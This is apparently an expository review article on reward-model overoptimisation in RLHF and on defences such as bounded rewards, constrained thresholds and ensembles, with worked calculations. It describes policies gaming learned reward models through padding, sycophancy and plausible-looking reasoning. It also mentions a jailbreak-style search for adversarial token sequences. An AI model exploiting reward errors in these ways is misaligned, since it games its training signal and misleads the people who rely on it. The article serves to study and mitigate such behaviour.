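# Bounding and hardening learned reward models against policy exploitation

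## Why a policy finds the errors in its reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements of the models' responses. Developers use it for goals they cannot write down as explicit rules, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a good summary. People compare responses, a network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the network scores highly. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits the method with much of ChatGPT's success. Today it is one of several training stages, along with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

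The reward model is the network that predicts people's choices, and the policy is the language model being trained. The reward model's score, called the proxy reward, stands in for what people want. Early in training, responses that score higher are usually better. Past some point, the score keeps rising while quality stalls and then falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or, more loosely, reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) lists padded answers, agreement with whatever the user believes, and reasoning written to look sound as typical results. It traces these to compression, because a single score summarises many human criteria. Very different responses can therefore receive the same score, and training favours whichever is easiest to produce.

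### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from the reference policy, a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. Labellers then judge its responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this process for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference pairs. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a different labeller would have reversed many of the pairs.

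The reward model is usually a copy of a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with a small linear head. It reads a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these numbers to preferences:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead raises that to 95%. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected pairs. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who produced their training data 72.4% of the time and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time.

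This loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and developers set it by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. The loss also sets no upper limit on scores, and it constrains them only on responses like those in the pairs. The reward model has to extrapolate when it scores a kind of response that no labeller has seen.

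### From a score to a policy

The policy then trains to maximise the average, over its own responses, of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy and β a constant that the developer chooses. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy has moved from the reference. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the responses close to those that the reward model saw in training. According to Lambert, it remains the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026.

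The optimal policy for this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If the score is true quality plus an error, the exponential splits into one factor for quality and one for error, so overrating a response raises its probability as much as an equal gain in quality would. With β at 0.1, a response that the reward model overrates by half a point becomes e⁵, or about 150, times more likely relative to an equally good response with a correct score. An underrated response almost disappears. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average and still produce a bad policy, because training concentrates probability on the responses that the reward model overrates.

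In practice, an algorithm approaches this solution in small steps. It samples responses, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored higher than expected. The difference between the actual and expected score is called the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in early work, estimates the expected score with a critic, another network that predicts at each token how much reward the response will earn. PPO also removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once an update has changed it by more than a set fraction. This limits the size of each step, but not how far the policy can move over many steps.

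Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to save memory, removes the critic. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 become advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. If an error raises the last score from 6 to 60, its advantage rises only to 1.73, but the other three become −0.62, −0.58 and −0.54, so the policy learns almost nothing about which of those three responses is best. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the advantages unchanged, which matters for any defence that rescales the reward.

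Best-of-n sampling applies the same pressure more simply, without any training. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the reference is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimisation with human judges. They trained summarising policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the policies' summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them.

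Tracing such a curve in detail takes more human labels than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. Its score served as the gold reward, the experiment's stand-in for true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels and supplied the proxy reward. The researchers then optimised against the proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and measured the gold reward as optimisation progressed.

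One answer sheet gives the flavour. The prompt was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With n = 10 the proxy picked "A sponge", at a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100 it picked a sentence about a tornado, at a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. (With n = 30,000 it picked a sentence about potholes, which the gold model rated above the sponge, a reminder that the gold model is a network too.)

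Single prompts jump about like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and with a and b as constants that depend on the reward model, Gao and colleagues fitted

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

where R is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy. They chose the best-of-n form on data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it held. The reinforcement-learning form has an infinite slope at d = 0 and so cannot be right very near the start.

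The reinforcement-learning curve has slope a − b − b·log d, so it peaks at log d = a/b − 1. With the illustrative values a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the peak is at log d = 1.5, or d = 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 20 nats. The gain there is b·d, or 0.90. It falls back to zero at log d = a/b = 2.5, or 148 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
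| 4 | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.90 (peak) |
| 64 | 8.0 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.39 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 225 | 15.0 | −0.62 |

More than half the gain in true reward arrives within the first nat of KL divergence. After the peak, the gain declines slowly, and a developer who watches only the proxy reward sees no sign of the decline. The gain always returns to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence of the peak, or at 4 times for best-of-n.

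Small changes in b have large effects. Lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gain at the peak from 0.90 to 1.55. In the reinforcement learning experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxy reward model got larger, while a stayed almost constant. More preference data also helped once the reward model had more than about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, it hardly beat chance, and extra passes over the same data did not help.

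Runs with different KL penalties earned the same gold reward at the same KL divergence, so the penalty only changed where on the curve training stopped, much as early stopping does. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters. If it holds, a developer who wants a higher or later peak has to change the reward.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also appears well outside the original set-up. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these algorithms too. When GPT-4 judged quality, the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit.

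*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, confirmed the pattern with real crowdworkers. Quality rose and then fell when the preferences came from people or from a varied pool of simulated annotators with added noise. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied all the labels, quality did not fall within the range tested. *AlpacaFarm* suggests that disagreement among annotators may worsen the reward model and so bring on the decline earlier. Noise cannot be the whole cause, since Gao and colleagues saw the decline with noise-free labels. Still, the GPT-4 result is a reason for caution about the survey by Wang and colleagues, which calls the decline a structural guarantee. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that the decline appears in most set-ups and that its onset varies a great deal.

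Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the policy must choose among responses using M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. They prove that the gain can never exceed

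s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The budget K limits how sharply the policy can select. The data limit it separately, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of that many random draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm. Tenfold data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation.

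Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. The peak gain followed √log M closely, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M fitted about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Across the whole range, 500 times the data raises √log M by only 40%. The bound sets an upper limit on the gain but does not explain why quality falls after the peak. The experiments covered only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, so the law remains untested on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

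The effect of policy size remains poorly known. Gao and colleagues found that a policy of 6 billion parameters gained less than one of 1.2 billion but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews this literature, points out that this finding compares only two sizes. It also cites work on other kinds of reward in which more capable agents reached higher proxy reward and lower true reward than weaker ones. Comparisons across training methods also need care because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A given number of nats therefore does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both.

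### Three sources of error

The curves show the damage but not its sources. Response length, the most familiar case, helps separate three sources that need different remedies.

A policy finds errors partly because it seeks high scores, and high scores tend to include error in the policy's favor. Suppose the proxy reward equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores four points above average is then on average two points better, and one that scores eight points above is four points better. Choosing the highest score therefore selects partly for noise, and the gap between score and quality grows with the score. Gao and colleagues prove that quality still keeps rising in this model, so this kind of noise cannot make quality fall as the policy is optimized further. Errors with heavier tails can, because the highest scores may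 then consist almost entirely of error. For example, a reward model that adds a little for every sentence, with no ceiling, will score a 3,000-word reply to a yes-or-no question above any sensible answer.

Another source of error is out-of-distribution responses, which are unlike those in the reward model's training data. If the training pairs contain answers of 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones really were better, training will push the reward model to score longer answers higher, without any examples of where the benefit ends. As the policy moves away from the reference, it produces more out-of-distribution responses. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main cause of the downturn and interpret b as a measure of it, which would explain why b shrinks as reward models grow and generalise better. They did not test this interpretation separately.

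The remaining source of error lies inside the familiar range, where some features correlate with preference but are not themselves quality. Informative answers tend to be longer, so length predicts preference, but a policy can add length without adding information. Stiennon and colleagues measured this bias directly by having labellers make small edits that improved a summary, then looking at the edits that also shortened it. Other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. In *AlpacaFarm*, the average response grew from 278 characters before optimisation to 570 under best-of-16, and was longer still under PPO. According to Wang and colleagues, later work attributes a large part of the measured gains of RLHF to length alone.

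A padded 3,000-word answer shows all three errors, but an answer padded from 200 words to 280 shows only the last. Its score is moderate and its length ordinary, so neither a cap on the reward nor an alarm for unusual responses would catch it. Correcting for length is not enough either. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training objective, overoptimisation persisted and may have worsened.

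### Proposals from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), a research agenda written before RLHF was applied to language models, proposed early versions of most current defences. One was to cap the maximum reward. The paper noted that a cap removes the incentive for rare strategies with enormous payoffs but does not stop a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no dirt from closing its eyes. Another proposal was an adversarial reward function. An ordinary reward function stays fixed while the policy probes it throughout training, whereas an adversarial one would search for cases that the policy's training treats as high in reward but a person would label low. The paper also suggested combining several rewards by their average, minimum or quantiles, and borrowing adversarial training and weight uncertainty from research on robust networks. Amodei and colleagues ran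 no experiments on these proposals, and they noted that some bad behaviours would still score well on all the combined rewards.

Researchers have since built and tested four kinds of defence that act on the reward itself. Capping or saturating the reward removes the incentive to score beyond a chosen level. Pessimistic methods discount a score where the reward model is uncertain, estimating that uncertainty from a single reward model or from disagreement within an ensemble. Compression methods pass the reward model's representation of a response through an information bottleneck, which keeps what predicts the label and discards other information. Retraining methods expand the reward model's training data with responses from the current policy or from a second policy that searches for errors.

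## What a bounded reward guarantees and what it leaves open

An upper bound on the reward limits how much reward a policy can receive for any single response. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the sigmoid function σ to the centred reward, which is a response's proxy reward minus that of a reference response, so the policy receives a reward between 0 and 1. How much this bound helps depends first on how large the reward model's errors can be.

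### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is a response's true value and X is the reward model's error. They ask whether a KL penalty alone can stop a policy from exploiting X. The answer depends on the tail of X, meaning how quickly the probability of an error above x shrinks as x grows. A tail is heavy if that probability falls more slowly than e^(−ax) for every a > 0.

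Take a large threshold t, and let q be the probability that a response from the reference policy has an error above t. Now construct a policy that produces such responses with probability c/t, where c is any constant, by making each of them more likely by the same factor. Their errors all exceed t, so they add roughly c or more to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log((c/t)/q).

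The first factor shrinks as t grows, while the logarithm grows because errors above t become rarer. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product goes to zero. The table applies the formula with c = 10, which corresponds to a gain of at least about 10 points of proxy reward.

| Probability of an error above t | KL divergence at t = 1,000 | KL divergence at t = 1,000,000 |
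|---|---|---|
| t^(−3), a heavy tail | 0.16 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| e^(−t) | 9.95 nats | 10 nats |
| Normal distribution, about e^(−t²/2) | 5,000 nats | 5 million nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy gains its 10 points with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Its true value doesn't rise, because only a tiny share of its responses changed and those were selected for their reward errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value V has a light tail, then as a policy's KL divergence approaches zero, its average V approaches the reference policy's. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while true value stays where it started. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The result also applies to language models, which write one token at a time, because the reward depends only on the finished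 text.

These policies show that the failure is possible under the KL penalty, but not that training will produce it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both grow, possibly along with true value. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. A policy trained this way can raise its average reward by making its rare bad responses more extreme, and stay at the target by letting the quality of its ordinary responses decline.

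The problem also arises without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider an optimiser that picks at random among all responses with a proxy reward above a threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a much heavier tail, the average true value of the selected responses falls back to the reference average as the threshold rises.

### Light-tailed errors

Errors with light tails do much less harm, provided that they are independent of true value. The optimal policy's weight on a response again splits into a factor for quality, exp(V/β), and one for error, exp(X/β). If X is independent of V, the second factor increases the weight on large errors equally at every level of quality, so it does not change the distribution of V. The policy reaches the same true value as it would with a perfect reward model, and if V has no upper limit, that value rises without limit as β falls. This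 argument needs the average of exp(X/β) to be finite for every β, which is true for a normal distribution but not for an exponential one once β is small enough. Kwa and colleagues nevertheless state their theorem for all light tails.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward model is then right on average at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails. Yet almost all of the highest scores go to ordinary responses with large errors, so selecting for a high proxy reward cannot raise average quality much. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, because a response near the top of the ordinary range needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score.)

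Kwa and colleagues then examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B Chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

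Random samples rarely reach extreme rewards, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed for jailbreaking language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 points of reward. Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 has less than half that divergence and would gain far more reward.

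This is fair evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical danger for these two reward models. It is indirect, since the researchers measured the tail of the whole reward instead of the error, and no search can cover all of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. It also does not explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not make quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, so that the features which earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. Padding is a plausible example. Bounding the reward rules out heavy tails but does not remove this dependence.

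### A limit on KL divergence

A bound on the reward also limits how far the policy has reason to move. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1. The reference policy has zero KL divergence from itself, so its score on the training objective is just its average reward. The optimal policy must score at least as well:

average reward of π − β · KL(π) ≥ average reward of π_ref.

The average rewards of the optimal and starting policies differ by at most 1, so the KL divergence is at most 1/β, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 200 nats at β = 0.005. The argument requires only that the optimal policy scores higher on the objective than the starting policy, so the limit also holds at any point in training when the policy has improved on the objective. If the reward is the sigmoid of the centred reward and the reference responses come from the reference policy, the starting policy's average reward is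 exactly one half by symmetry, and the limit halves to 5 and 100 nats.

The ceiling also prevents the optimal policy from making any response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy, a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Even at β = 0.005, the adversarial sequence that Kwa and colleagues found would keep a log-probability below −1,100, so the policy would in effect never produce it.

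These limits hold however bad the reward model is, but they may not be tight enough to prevent overoptimisation. On the earlier illustrative curve for reinforcement learning, true quality peaks at 20 nats and falls back to its starting level by 148. A limit of 10 nats would keep the policy in the range where quality is still rising, but a limit of 200 would allow it to lose the entire gain. Without a KL penalty (β = 0), there is no limit.

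The bound must also apply to each response separately. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that instead applies a sigmoid to the policy's average reward. If errors have heavy tails, a few responses with enormous scores can raise that average as high as needed while barely increasing KL divergence. Nearly optimal policies then have almost no more true value than the reference policy.

Clipping also discards information when large rewards or losses are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its rewards were clipped, the agent would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Clipping does less damage when the reward is already a rough proxy, as in Atari games, where researchers routinely clip score changes to between −1 and 1.

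### The ranking of responses

The sigmoid is an increasing function, so it preserves the reward model's ranking of responses to a prompt. A response wrongly ranked first stays first, and best-of-n sampling picks the same response with or without the sigmoid. Centring on a fixed reference score changes even less, because it subtracts the same number from the score of every response to a prompt. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) shows that, for a broad family of penalties that includes KL divergence, rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt have the same optimal policy.

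The sigmoid does shrink the gaps between rewards. Suppose a good answer has a centred reward of 2 and the reward model overrates a padded answer at 4. Without shaping, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the good one by e^20, or about 500 million. The sigmoid turns the two rewards into 0.88 and 0.98, and the factor falls to 2.8. If the reference policy rarely pads its answers, the good answer will still be more likely.

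The protection depends on both the sigmoid and the KL penalty. At β = 0.005, the shaped rewards again multiply the odds by about 600 million. As β approaches zero, the policy converges on the response the reward model ranks first, regardless of the curve's shape. A hard ceiling such as min(r, 2) instead gives both answers the same reward, so the odds between them stay the same as under the reference policy. But it also removes every correct distinction between responses that score above the ceiling.

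Bounding the reward does little to remove errors below the ceiling. Suppose two answers have centred rewards of 0 and 0.5, and the second differs only in being slightly longer. The sigmoid is near its steepest in this range, so the bounded rewards still differ by 0.12, and the policy learns to write the longer answer.

### Saturation under GRPO

Once a reward saturates, further gains in proxy reward barely change it, so the policy should have little left to learn. GRPO can undo this by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four responses to a prompt have centred rewards of 5, 6, 7 and 8. The sigmoid puts all four above 0.99, with a standard deviation of about 0.0025.

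| Centred reward | After the sigmoid | Minus the group's mean | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9933 | −0.0041 | −1.64 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.9991 | 0.0017 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0023 | 0.91 |

The third column shows that the sigmoid saturates as intended, leaving the policy almost nothing to gain. The advantages in the last column are still of ordinary size. Without the sigmoid they would be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the sigmoid changes how the four responses compare but not the overall strength of the update. These numbers are calculated from the two formulas, not taken from a reported experiment.

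Training for longer does not restore the saturation. Far above zero, the sigmoid's distance from 1 shrinks by nearly the same factor with each extra point, so rewards of 15, 16, 17 and 18 produce almost the same advantages as rewards of 5, 6, 7 and 8. The advantages start to shrink only when the standard deviation falls below the small constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The limit of 1/β also fails if the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, because dividing the rewards by a standard deviation of 0.0025 weakens the penalty relative to the reward as much as making β 400 times smaller.

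The sigmoid has no effect in groups of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that normalising two rewards keeps only the sign of their difference, which an increasing function like the sigmoid doesn't change.

Several experiments have found related problems with normalisation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that when a reward model's scores are noisy and close together, dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the noise. Removing the division improved the quality and diversity of responses. In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes reward hacking to the same effect, because reward models give almost identical scores to similar images. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained agents with an added reward whose total over an episode was bounded, but still measured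 advantages with magnitudes between 5 and 9. The algorithm normalised over pools of up to 200 steps, which allows magnitudes of up to about 14.

None of these experiments tested a sigmoid on a learned reward model. Fu and colleagues did, and found that it helped less under GRPO than under PPO. They attribute the difference to a bounded reward stabilising the critic, which GRPO doesn't have. The restored advantages are another possible cause, and both explanations could be true.

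A simple remedy is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes. The policy would then train on the values in the third column of the table. Saturation can also persist after normalisation when the developer adds the capped reward to others. If the other rewards still vary within the group, they determine the standard deviation, and the saturated reward contributes almost nothing.

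### Holding each reward at a threshold

A developer can also bound the policy's average reward. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) look for each reward's "proxy point", the value beyond which true quality starts to fall. They then train the policy to reach that value and stay there.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the line matches the wording of the real reply. The other was 1 if a classifier assigned the line the same intent as the real reply (such as asking a question or giving information) and 0 if not. They used the average of six automatic measures of text quality and diversity as a stand-in for true quality. They chose measures that would rise and then fall under optimisation, and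 did not intend them to represent human preferences.

When the researchers trained policies on either reward alone, without a KL penalty (β = 0), quality rose and then fell. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this is direct evidence that a bounded reward can still be overoptimised. The researchers found the proxy points by fitting a surface to quality as a function of both rewards and taking its highest point. The constrained runs used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. The intent threshold means that 48% of lines should match the intent of the real reply.

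The most successful version minimises KL divergence subject to each average reward equalling its threshold. During training, each reward's weight rises while its average is below the threshold and falls while it is above. The weight can become negative, which penalises the policy for scoring higher, whereas a sigmoid only removes the incentive to score higher. A second version requires each reward to reach at least its threshold, and its weights cannot become negative.

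Over 128,000 training steps and five random seeds, both versions achieved higher quality than PPO with fixed weights, and the version with equality constraints did slightly better than the other. The other version drifted past the intent threshold, which may explain the difference. When the researchers trained for three times as long, the equality version remained more stable than PPO. A third approach maximised the rewards while keeping them below their thresholds. It did worse, probably because its training was unstable.

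The thresholds have to be accurate. Lowering them by 10% made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner, while raising them by 10% led to overoptimisation. Thresholds from the joint surface also worked better than thresholds found for each reward separately. Finding them takes repeated measurements of true quality, including some from policies that have already passed the peak. A variant that searches for the thresholds within a single run saves computation but still needs those measurements. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single learned reward model and located the threshold in the same way, by training without a KL penalty and comparing the results with a gold model.

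Because the threshold applies to an average, the method also has the weakness that Kwa and colleagues identified. It seeks a given average reward at the lowest possible KL divergence, which is trivial when the reward error is heavy-tailed, since a few responses with extreme scores are enough. METEOR and the intent score cannot give such scores, but a learned reward model with unbounded scores might. Capping the reward for each response before averaging would remove this weakness.

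### Constraining scores while training the reward model

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) intervene earlier, during reward model training. The Bradley–Terry loss always falls as the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses widens. Hong and colleagues found that reward models widen this gap mainly by lengthening their hidden states, the vectors that the final layer turns into scores. They argue that these lengths become uneven, which makes the scores generalise poorly to new responses.

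Their remedy, batch sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss:

λ · (average of all scores in the batch)².

The formula constrains only the average score, though Hong and colleagues present it as a penalty on extreme scores. A batch with scores of 10, −10, 1 and −1 incurs no penalty, while a batch in which every score is 1 does. The method therefore sets no upper limit on scores. It mostly fixes the zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined. Moving the zero point does not by itself change the optimal policy, so any benefit has to come from the penalty's effect on what the reward model learns. Hong and colleagues found that hidden states varied less in length with the penalty, but their explanation relies on a gradient that treats each score separately, which the formula does not do.

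The results are better than this analysis suggests. Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 examples labelled by a gold model, ArmoRM, and tested them on new prompts and on responses from four language models absent from the training data. In every test, the penalised reward models agreed with the gold model more closely than the alternatives did. One alternative, which stopped rewarding a wider gap between two responses' scores once the gap reached a set size, only occasionally beat the standard loss.

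The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against 3-billion-parameter reward models using RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of the others without dividing by the standard deviation. The gold reward stopped improving in the second half of training with the standard reward model, but was still rising when training ended with the penalised one, so the experiment does not show where it would peak.

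In a larger test, Hong and colleagues compared 8-billion-parameter reward models trained with the penalty against a published model trained on the same preference data. On the RM-Bench benchmark, accuracy on the hardest comparisons rose from 47.8% to 52.1% at λ = 0.001 and to 55.7% at λ = 0.01. Accuracy on the easiest comparisons fell from 88.4% to 85.0% at λ = 0.001 and to 81.9% at λ = 0.01, so the overall score stayed at about 70%.

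They used the model with λ = 0.001 to train a policy and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares responses and the scoring corrects for length. The policy won 9.02% of comparisons, against 8.41% for the policy trained with the published reward model. The researchers report this as a 7% gain, which is a relative figure; the absolute difference is 0.6 percentage points. The policies differed much more in average response length, which was 1,337 for the new policy and 2,180 for the other. Since the researchers did not train the published model, other differences in training may account for part of either result.

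## Penalising disagreement among several reward models

Bounding a reward does not change how the reward model ranks responses, so its ranking mistakes remain. Combining several reward models can change the ranking, because a response that one model overrates may receive ordinary scores from the others.

Reward models trained separately on the same pairs should agree about responses like those in the pairs, because the same examples constrain all of them. On an out-of-distribution response, such as a 3,000-word answer when the training answers were all short, each model's score depends on chance details of training, such as its random starting weights and the order of the examples. One model may keep adding reward for every extra sentence while another levels off. Researchers therefore treat disagreement within such an ensemble as a sign of uncertainty, and pessimistic methods lower the reward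 for responses on which the models disagree.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for combining the scores r₁, …, r_k of k reward models:

mean: (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum (worst-case optimisation): min(r₁, …, r_k)

variance-penalised mean: mean − λ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ is a constant the developer chooses. The table applies the rules to two answers to the same question. Model 1 badly overrates the padded answer.

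| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Penalised, λ = 0.1 | Penalised, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise answer | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Padded answer | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.13 | 1.29 | 0.44 |

The mean selects the padded answer, because Model 1's error, even divided by four, is large enough to put that answer ahead. The minimum selects the concise answer. The variance-penalised mean selects the padded answer when λ is below about 0.24 and the concise answer when λ is higher.

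Both pessimistic rules can also reject good responses. The minimum suppresses a response if a single model underrates it. The variance penalty lowers the reward whether the outlying score is high or low. If the padded answer's scores were 6.0, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.3, all four models would prefer it to the concise answer, yet at λ = 0.5 its reward would be only 0.40. The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

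Taking the minimum makes sense only if the models share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined. If one model scores every response to a prompt three points lower than the others do, the minimum will always be that model's score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes the zero point by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair. Hong and colleagues later used a similar penalty for a whole batch.

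### Ensembles against a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues adapted the set-up of Gao and colleagues to openly available models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, trained on human preferences, supplied the gold reward. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The five reward models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same data, usually 46,000 comparisons. They differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

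The first tests used best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter reward models, up to n = 12,500 (a KL divergence of 8.4 nats). Without label noise, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and none of the three rules led to a decline. With label noise, the improvement reached about 75%, and the gold reward declined under the mean but not under the minimum or the variance penalty.

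Under PPO, which moves the policy much further from the reference, the pessimistic rules alone reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty of β = 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required β = 0.2, which substantially reduced the final gold reward. A likely reason is that a KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference policy, including improvements, whereas a pessimistic ensemble mainly discourages the departures on which its members disagree.

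The variance of scores within the ensemble supports this explanation. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean score, but only about 20% under a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The policy had learned to avoid responses on which the reward models disagreed. Ensembles of four or five members did better than ensembles of three, with little difference between four and five. The gains from using an ensemble added to those from larger reward models and more data.

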